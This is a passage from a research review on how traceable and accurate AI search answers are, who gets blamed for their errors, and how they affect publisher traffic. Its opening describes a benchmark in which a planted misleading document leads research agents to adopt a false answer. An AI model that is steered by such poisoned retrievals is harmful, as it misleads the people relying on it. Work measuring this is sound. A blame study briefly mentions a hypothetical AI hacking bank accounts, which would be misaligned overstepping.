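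Four models that did well without the extra article did very badly with it. GPT-5.4 fell from 82% correct to 16%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. In most of the new errors, the models gave the planted answer. A second research system using GPT-5.4 also fell, from 70% to 22%, so the failure wasn't limited to one way of building an agent.

In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the planted document, the search returned at least one genuine record. But the agent searched less, an average of 4.5 times instead of 7.1, and found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. In two runs that the researchers read closely, the agent gave the false answer even after it had retrieved records that disproved it.

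*DRNoise* uses a simple model to show how stopping early can produce errors even in an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose disproving the false claim takes three further steps, and before each step there is a 20% chance that the agent stops and accepts the claim. It has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 chance of completing all three, or about 51%, so it gives the false answer about 49% of the time. Allowing more searches doesn't help, because the agent has already chosen to stop.

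Further tests with GPT-5.4 changed the instructions or the available evidence.

| Conditions | Tasks correct (of 100) |
|---|---|
| No misleading document | 81 |
| Misleading document added | 12 |
| With a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| With an instruction to check summaries against records | 67 |
| With one document that states the true answer directly | 63 |
| With all the records and the misleading document supplied at once | 91 |

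The last row shows that the model could usually work out which source was wrong when it didn't have to search. The specific instruction helped a great deal, but its author knew what kind of trap to expect. The apparent quality of the source mattered less. Presenting the false claim as an official audit report made almost no difference. Even when the claim appeared as a hedged post on an anonymous forum, the agent adopted it in 54% of the tasks it had solved before.

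The benchmark uses invented supplier records, which are very different from medical papers, and it deliberately puts the false answer in one convenient sentence while scattering the truth. Retractions are easier in one respect, because the notice states plainly that readers shouldn't rely on the paper. That resembles the test that included a document stating the true answer directly, in which the agent still gave the planted answer for 29 of the 81 tasks it had originally solved. The agent in that test was already looking for the answer, whereas an agent would find a retraction notice only if something prompted it to search for one. If the software checks the status of every retrieved paper, finding the notice doesn't depend on the agent deciding to look.

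## Audits of whether an AI answer can be traced to its source

Software can look up a paper's status only if the paper behind an answer can be identified. Readers can't question, correct or penalize a producer they can't find, so direct accountability also depends on traceability. Since early 2025, journalists and researchers have been testing whether answers can be traced to their sources in chatbots, browsers and search engines that the public uses.

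### Three failures of sourcing

Some answers have no source, so the reader has nothing to check. This includes answers that link only to invented pages, although the links look like sources until someone clicks on them.

Other answers link to the wrong source: a different article, an unofficial copy or an outlet that never reported the claim. A reader who complains will then contact the wrong people, and the cited outlet may get the blame.

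An answer can also link to the right page but make a claim the page doesn't support. Readers are least likely to notice this error, because they have to open the page and compare it with the answer. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests citations in medical answers, cites earlier research suggesting that readers often treat a citation as proof in itself.

Even a link without any of these faults doesn't make a claim true, since it may lead to a retracted paper.

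### Finding the article behind an excerpt

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published one of the first large tests, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025. The center took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. It gave an excerpt from each article to eight chatbots with web search and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries.

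The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for the AI search engine Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered.

Wrong and missing sources were both common. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, and it often made up the link even when it had named the right article.

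Contracts between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee a link to the publisher's own page. Perplexity had a partnership with the *Texas Tribune*, but for three of the ten *Tribune* articles its paid version cited copies on other websites. If the *Tribune* later corrected its own page, those copies might stay wrong. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one.

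The 60% is not an error rate for ordinary use, since few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from. Some publishers had blocked the chatbots' crawlers, so declining to answer may have been the best response to excerpts from their articles. The center chose only excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the original among its first three results. The articles were therefore easy to find, but comparing the chatbots with Google would be unfair because the center had already excluded Google's failures.

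### Journalists grade answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a test closer to normal use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers.

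The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy, at 20%. All four chatbots had similar accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of answers.

Sourcing varied far more between assistants. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to a different outlet or to nothing. The questions may have encouraged this, because each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

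Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both left those jobs.

A link sometimes made such an error easy to catch. Copilot cited a 2006 BBC article for its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford. The article was real and relevant, but anyone who opened it could see that it was almost 20 years old.

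Other answers changed what the source had reported. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still underway. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it unfair to the police and thought the same mistake in a news story would bring an editorial complaint. Of the answers that used direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. Perplexity, for example, put "drastic pay reductions" inside a quotation from a union leader who had said "savage pay cuts".

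Invented links can hurt a broadcaster that has done nothing wrong. Norway's NRK found links to pages that had never existed on its site, and worried that readers would think it had deleted stories on divisive subjects without explanation.

The graders had an interest in the result because they were judging how AI companies handled work from the graders' own employers. One participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, was among several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI over copyright. Anyone can check a factual error, such as one about the Pope, but whether a weak citation counts as "significant" depends on the grader's judgment.

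### Same-day news in six languages

Chatbots did much better on short factual questions early the next year. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search for two weeks in February. This is the study in which a chatbot gave the wrong share of Indian merchant mariners. An AI model wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC stories in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and the six models gave 12,600 answers.

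The table combines these results with the citation rates that Stanford HAI reported. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 English questions per model, each containing a false detail.

| Model | Correct | Answers that cited the BBC | Correct with a false detail in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 6.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 4.1% | 55% |
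| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% | not tested |

Every model did worst in Hindi, with average accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. On Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local stories, which are harder to find in any language.

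Most of the 1,497 wrong answers resulted from errors in the search. The model found nothing useful in 39% of cases, and about a third were substitutions like the merchant-mariner answer. Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to classify the errors, and at least two of the three agreed on about 91% of them.

The BBC citation rates are a weak measure of how well each product searches. The BBC tells AI companies not to crawl its site and has threatened Perplexity with legal action, so a company that complies will rarely cite it. Grok 4's high rate may mean xAI is less careful about such restrictions. The rates for the Gemini models may also be too low, because their links pass through Google redirect addresses that the researchers couldn't trace automatically.

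A publisher that blocks crawlers can therefore lose credit for its reporting. Claude and GPT-5 answered most questions about BBC stories correctly but almost never named the BBC. Some of those answers will have come from outlets that did their own reporting, and others from outlets that repeated the BBC's. In the second case, the BBC got no credit for its work, and a reader who found a mistake would not have known to report it to the BBC.

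The share of answers with at least one link ranged from 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models that cited more often weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate but the second-lowest accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues counted links without checking whether the linked pages supported the answers, so the study can't show how often a correct answer came with a link that didn't support it.

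The high scores also depended on the multiple-choice format. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions with and without the answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which AI model did the grading. People who ask chatbots about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy they get.

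False details in the question did more damage. One BBC story reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in a conservative plan called Project 2025, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the figure "according to the Heritage Foundation" instead. A model that answered 53% had found the right number but attributed it to the wrong organization. GPT-5 accepted false details like this one 64% of the time.

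Suzgun and colleagues wrote these questions to mislead, so the scores don't measure everyday accuracy. But people often misremember who said something, and a chatbot that goes along with the mistake makes it harder for them to find the real source.

### Summaries of a page that is already open

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues studied web browsers that summarize the page on the screen, and so can't retrieve the wrong article. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, and used GPT-5.5 to compare each summary sentence with the article.

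On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5% and neither confirmed nor ruled out the other 14.7%. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, and Chrome the lowest, at 76.6%. People who checked 880 of the sentences agreed with GPT-5.5 on 94% of them.

Unconfirmed sentences could still be true. Some added accurate background, and others summarized different material on the same page. One of the contradicted sentences corrected a mistake in the article. Claims with no basis in the article made up only about 1% of the sentences people checked, but they appeared in 9 of the 90 summaries in that sample.

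Misattribution was the main fault in the contradicted sentences. For example, if two senators each made a different claim, a summary might report that both had made both claims. Misattribution occurred in 11 of the 19 contradicted sentences that people found, but with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It was also the largest category among the unconfirmed sentences, at 40 of 144.

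Such errors matter more for accountability than their number suggests, because they make a named person responsible for someone else's words. The reader has the article open and can check the summary against it, but most people who ask for a summary want to avoid reading the article.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the startup Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. Oumi entered 4,326 difficult factual questions into Google in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

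The share of overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct overviews whose linked pages didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi counts an overview as trustworthy only if it is correct and its linked pages support every claim in it, and 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews met that standard.

An answer could be wrong even when it linked to the right page. When asked about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, but linked to a website that listed him as a member.

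Oumi sells tools for building AI models like the one that did the checking. Oumi also compared claims with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so support elsewhere on the same page may not have counted. Google objected that the questions contain errors and don't resemble what people search for. Oumi itself raises a more basic problem, which is that Google may use pages it doesn't show, so that a reader who checks every link still won't find where the claim came from.

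*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that Google cited credible sources and that nearly one in nine claims lacked support, compared with one in three in Oumi's test of the same product. Oumi's harder questions and stricter standard probably explain part of the difference.

### Health and research answers

*Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit from October 2026, examined Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. Of the 24,060 statements in them, the researchers could score only 12,175, about half, against a cited source. Some of the rest had no citation. For the others, the researchers couldn't open every cited page and found no support on the ones they could open. A patient couldn't have checked those statements either. One overview contained an instruction to keep a child awake that appeared on none of the pages it cited.

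The researchers scored the statements with HallOumi, an earlier version of the model Oumi used. They checked 100 statements themselves and agreed with HallOumi on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, they found support that HallOumi had missed, so automatic checks like this can make sourcing look worse than it is. Oumi's own check of the newer version found few mistakes but covered only 25 accurate overviews.

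Missing sources are still a problem when a model answers without searching. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gave several leading models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The four models used in their standard form produced no relevant PubMed identifiers, the numbers that lead to specific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references in the style of "Wolfe et al., 2016", and a PubMed search for that reference returned more than 600 results. The paper proposes a competing system that links each claim to a source, so the researchers had a reason to choose a test that ordinary models would fail.

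Research agents almost always cite something. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two sets of tests. In one, of 100 PhD-level tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's agent and 94% from Claude with search. In the other, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

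In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), when agents searched more, their claims became less accurate, but their links worked and matched the topic as well as before. A developer who tested only the links would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Asking the model for an exact quotation with each claim makes checking easier. A simple program can check whether the quoted words appear on the cited page, which catches invented pages and many wrong ones. *Verifiable by Construction* tests models in this way and then has another model judge whether the quotation supports the claim. A reader could make the same judgment in seconds, without searching through a long guideline.

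### Why the figures do not form one trend

In the headline results, chatbots went from mostly wrong in early 2025 to mostly right a year later. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the tests differ too much to show how much.

| Test | Answers collected | Task | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | February 2025 | Identify the article behind an excerpt | Researchers | Over 60% wrong |
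| EBU | May–June 2025 | Answer news questions in prose | Journalists | 45% with a significant issue |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Choose one of five answers about same-day news | Answer key | 88% correct |
| Xia and colleagues | February–March 2026 | Summarize an open article | GPT-5.5 | 83% of sentences supported |
| Oumi | February 2026 | Answer difficult factual questions | AI models | 91% correct, 39% correct and fully supported |

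The difference between the tasks could explain much of the apparent improvement. A chatbot failed the Tow Center's test if it couldn't name the source, but it could get a question right on the BBC multiple-choice test without citing anything. A random guess on the BBC test was right one time in five, and with web search turned off, the models still got 51% to 61% of the English questions right.

Results also depend on whether an audit counts sentences or whole answers. In the browser study, on average 77% of the sentences in a Chrome summary were supported, but only 12% of Chrome's summaries had support for every sentence. The EBU's journalists graded whole answers, so their 45% can't be compared with the browser study's 17% of unsupported sentences.

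The tests also have only some AI brands in common, and those brands usually ran different models in each test. The companies have since replaced most of those models.

Two comparisons over time are more useful because the graders and the type of question stayed roughly the same. The BBC ran its first test in December 2024, six months before the international one. Between the two tests, the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the number with no direct link at all fell from 25 out of 362 to 1 out of 237. Some of the chatbots were paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the real improvement may be larger.

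In the other audit, by Oumi, the answers became more accurate while their links supported them less often. Both changes can be real, because a newer model may add more correct facts from its training to an overview, whether or not the linked pages contain them. Longer overviews would have the same effect, since each extra claim might go beyond the sources.

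## Surveys and usage data on who gets the blame and the credit

A reader who catches an error in an AI answer can easily blame the publisher named beside it. Reputation encourages careful work only if the people who were careless get the blame and those who did good work get the credit. Researchers have studied blame mainly by asking people about it. They have studied credit by counting clicks, visits and contributions, which measure only part of it.

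### Whom people in Britain hold responsible

In October 2025 the BBC published a survey of about 2,000 people across the UK on errors in AI summaries of the news. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 36% of adults thought AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, while 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules. Another 23% thought news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when the AI summary introduced the error. Yet 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

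The 23% and the 35% can both be right, because they seem to come from different kinds of question. The first three figures add up to 90%, as they would if each person had picked one answer from a list and the other 10% had picked something else or didn't know. Someone who blames the AI company most and the newspaper a little would then count only toward the AI company. That same person could still be among the 35%, who agreed with a single statement and didn't have to rank anyone. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and the BBC describes this group as agreeing "instinctively". The 23% is therefore probably closer to the share who hold news providers most responsible, and the 35% to the share who give them some of the responsibility.

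Answers depend on what the question covers, too. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, also based on research for the BBC with 2,000 UK adults in 2025, reports that 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media. That is twice the BBC's 31%, but it concerns AI in the media generally, including broadcasters' own use of it.

All these questions ask who *should* be responsible. They don't show what people do after finding an error, such as cancelling a subscription.

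Even so, a newspaper evidently risks some blame for a summary it neither wrote nor approved. Ponsford describes an answer in which Gemini, asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, cited a satirical segment on Radio France and linked to a *Telegraph* video on YouTube. A misled reader could have complained to either outlet, and neither could have prevented the error by being more careful. Such blame gives producers no reason to take care, because careful producers receive it too, and it can also reduce what producers gain from a good reputation.

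### How mock jurors divide the fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving AI. Each person judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

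Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI at least once. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, which the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm.

Three jurors who gave identical first answers in the manuscript case show where the AI's share can go.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
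|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

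Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the fault shifts to the victim or the user. If any clear rise in either one's share counts, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). This includes people like the second juror, who didn't change their view of how the three compared. If only a rise beyond a proportional increase counts, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The lower figure better reflects how often jurors turned against the victim or user. The higher one shows how often those two would lose money compared with a rule that makes companies liable for everything their AI does.

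No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the leakage may be people giving slightly different numbers when asked again.

The weight-loss case most resembles an ordinary health question. A man got a diet plan from an AI system and gave it to his friend, who followed it despite the AI's advice to see a doctor. When jurors could no longer assign fault to the AI, they put an average of 64% of the fault on the friend who was harmed. In one group of 54 judgments, jurors assigned the company no fault in 49. But the researchers had written this case so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Jurors might blame the company much more if the plan had come from a retracted trial that the company could have checked.

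The cases also had no producer, such as a scientist whose paper the AI had misreported, so they can't show how much blame a scientist would get. Other experiments suggest that naming another party affects how people assign blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average blame rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of one, but they didn't see the AI as less of a cause. If the same applies to false answers, naming a chatbot's developer could reduce the blame on its users more than the blame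 on anyone else.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change their findings when they know how much money depends on them. Under one rule, a victim who bears half the fault or more gets nothing. One juror who learned of this rule lowered the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare. Across four rules with a sharp cutoff, knowing the rule raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of the cutoff by about 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6.

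They conclude that lawmakers could safely adopt joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full compensation from any careless company or user who was partly at fault. The rule would help when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who can't pay. It would not help the victims in 23 of the 97 judgments, where the blame shifted to the victim alone.

### False citations of real scholars

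AI tools can also attach a scholar's name to work that doesn't exist. On March 31, 2026, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to apologize and tell her that the journal had retracted an article that falsely cited her and five other scholars. Retraction Watch reported the case that September in *Above and beyond* (2026). Richardson praised the editor for contacting everyone the false citations might have harmed, and said she suspected that most such citations are never discovered.

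She did not cause the error and could not have prevented it. She learned of it because an editor was responsible for the article and chose to write to her. If a chatbot gives someone a false reference in a private conversation, the scholar named in it will usually not find out.

Editors sometimes miss fabricated references, even in papers they coauthored. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a paper whose last author was the editor in chief of the journal that published it. The paper criticized websites where people comment on published research, and it cited a nonexistent article attributed to Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by three editors of the *Journal of Further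 and Higher Education* were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Such references are a common sign of AI use but don't prove it.

Citations of nonexistent papers are increasing quickly. *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (Price, 2026) summarizes a letter to the *Lancet* for which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one paper in 277 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, so it rose about tenfold in a little over two years. Topaz's team used AI to separate fabricated references from badly formatted ones, and the AI may have misclassified some. The count includes all nonexistent papers, whether or not the supposed author is a real person.

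A false citation gives a scholar credit and possibly blame, since readers may think she supports a claim she has never made or would reject. Her reputation then depends partly on something she didn't do.

### Clicks when an AI summary appears

Most research on credit is about whether people still visit the pages that AI answers draw on. In July 2025, Pew Research Center published widely cited figures based on 900 American adults who shared a month of their web browsing. During March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data more fully in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*.

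| What people did next | No AI Overview | AI Overview on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 15% of visits | 8% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | – | 1% of visits |
| Ended their browsing session | 16% of visits | 26% of visits |

The overviews may not have caused all of this difference. Google shows them more often for questions and longer searches, and some people making those searches may have wanted a quick fact that they could have read in an ordinary search result. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, although it was smaller for longer searches. They make no claim about causes. They reran the searches in April to find out which ones produced an overview, but Google may have shown some people a different page in March. Such errors would tend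 to make any real difference look smaller.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment, which gives much stronger evidence. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third was sent to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode.

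On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, so the overviews reduced clicks by about 38%. On other searches the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension changed nothing else. People who saw overviews didn't search more, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. They also reported that information was no easier to find.

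In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They also tested Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors. People who clicked through stayed on the page about as long as those in the other group and were no less likely to leave immediately.

Cited sources received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment and a similar share in Pew's data, where they got roughly one click for every eight on an ordinary result. Both studies suggest that clicks on an overview's citations replace only a small part of the traffic the overview takes away.

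The participants belonged to an online survey panel and used Chrome on desktop computers. The effect might differ on phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that an overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

### Traffic to news publishers

Publishers have seen large falls in traffic, but the causes are harder to identify than in an experiment. Visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic for publishers.

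The fall looks steeper because it is measured from November 2024, when the US presidential election sent many people looking for news. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gives a fall of only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites and end in the same month, visits from Google were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023.

The election can't explain Chartbeat's newer figures. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that visits from Google searches to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's rate of decline. This period overlaps with the earlier one, so the two falls shouldn't be added together. AI Overviews became more common over the period, and people moved some of their questions to chatbots. But Google can also change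 how it ranks websites, and readers may have been less interested in the news.

Publishers made up some of the lost search traffic from other sources. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that more readers came directly to publishers' sites, from other pages on the same site, and through links whose origin Chartbeat can't see, such as those in private messages. A reader who goes straight to a newspaper's site probably knows its name, so a direct visit may do more for the paper's reputation than a visit from a search. The loss is also uneven, and Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) suggests that larger publishers have found more ways to replace search visitors.

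Two other common statistics are easy to misread. Search engines' share of page views fell to 12% for North American publishers, but *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out that a lower share doesn't by itself mean fewer visits from search. The share can fall because other traffic grew. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that American visits to the top news sites fell by 30%, from a peak of about 68 million to 47.6 million. That chart also starts from the election month and ends in August, when people often follow the news less.

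Google was keeping more users on its own pages long before it had AI Overviews. Since the 2010s, it has answered some searches with boxes that quote a website or display a fact. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of searches ended without a click in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026. The share rose by about 2.3 percentage points a year between 2019 and 2024, and nearly 4 a year after that. If the earlier trend had continued, more than half of the recent rise would have happened anyway.

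### Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites

The effect of AI search summaries on traffic is easier to isolate for Wikipedia than for news sites because Wikipedia publishes its traffic figures and covers the same subjects in many languages. Google made AI Overviews a standard feature in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions.

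Before May 2024, the average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December it received 3,559, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German articles also fell, by 10.8%. English Wikipedia traffic was therefore about 5.5% lower than it would have been had it followed the German trend (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945). The French comparison gives 4.8%. Someone who looked only at the English figures would have blamed the overviews for the full 15.7%, almost three times the fall estimated from the German comparison.

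The estimated loss is still about 100 million visits a month. It probably understates the effect on people who saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and most searches there didn't produce one. But something else might have reduced English traffic after May 2024. The paper's result holds if any such changes were at most about 40% as large as the biggest one in the months before, but may not hold if they were larger. The method also doesn't count readers that Wikipedia lost to chatbots in all three languages.

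The paper estimates that a site that sells advertising earns about $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views. Wikipedia stands to lose volunteers rather than advertising revenue. An earlier study that the paper cites, by Lyu and colleagues in 2025, found that after ChatGPT's release, the popular new articles most similar to what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than the others. There was weaker evidence that people also edited them less.

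The effect on contributors is clearer at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions and earn points for good answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) estimated that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Layoffs at American technology companies that winter and Stack Overflow's ban on answers written by ChatGPT could also have contributed to the fall.

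Fewer questions don't necessarily mean that experts lose credit, but they do give experts fewer chances to be recognized for answering them, since a programmer who gets help from ChatGPT has no reason to post a question. Burtch and colleagues found in another 2024 study that the people who left Stack Overflow were mainly newer users, and that programming communities on the discussion site Reddit didn't shrink. They suggest that social ties kept people on Reddit.

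### Recognition from being cited

More recent evidence from Reddit points the other way. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* describes a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more people commented on Reddit, and left more comments, after AI Overviews began to draw on it. Reddit seldom appears at the top of ordinary search results, but Google's overviews cite it more than almost any other site. AI answers may therefore benefit sources that few people would have found otherwise, while sites that often rank first, such as Wikipedia, have more to lose.

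Earlier services that collected links to the news usually helped publishers. When Google News shut down in Spain, Spanish news sites lost visitors. But people had to click on those links to read the story, whereas an AI Overview often gives them what they wanted to know.

The *Washington Post* tested AI answers on its own website in late 2024. It randomly assigned 37,561 readers who used the site's search box to see either a list of articles or the same list with an AI answer that cited up to five of them. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers spread readers' attention more widely, although the groups differed slightly before the test. The result is encouraging for journalists whose work would otherwise be hard to find through search. But every cited article belonged to the *Post*, and every reader was already on its site, so the experiment doesn't show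 that a newspaper would gain from being cited by Google or OpenAI.

Publishers seem to see some value in such citations. Abu-Fadel describes editors at Axios, the *Athletic* and the *Guardian* trying to measure how often AI answers include their work, though experts say nobody has found a reliable way to make this happen more often. The effort could reward careful reporting if AI systems cite reliable sources more often, but it could also reward whatever style of writing the systems pick up.

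Someone who reads "according to the *Guardian*" in an answer may trust the *Guardian* more without opening the link, so clicks don't measure all of this recognition. But the answer has to name the source, and some models that answered questions about BBC stories correctly almost never cited the BBC. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that answers which hide their sources transfer authority from authors to the company that runs the system. Ozturkcan attributes this to design choices, which companies could change by displaying sources prominently. The argument is conceptual, and none of these studies measured how much recognition a visible name brings when the reader doesn't click.

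### Whether experts have become less careful

Lost visits lower the income that some producers earn from their reputation, so these producers probably have less incentive to be careful. None of these studies shows that they have become less careful as a result.

The closest test comes from Stack Overflow, where Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in post quality, measured by other users' votes, even as the number of posts fell. Votes are a rough measure, and six months may be too short for habits to change. But if losing their audience had quickly made contributors careless, some sign of it should have appeared in this data.

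A 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu suggests that people contribute less when their audience shrinks. After the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China in 2005, contributors elsewhere, who could still use the site, cut their contributions to the Chinese edition by 42.8% on average. Zhang and Zhu thought these contributors had lost some of the social rewards of writing for a large group. But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers, and it was far more drastic than a 5% fall in search traffic.

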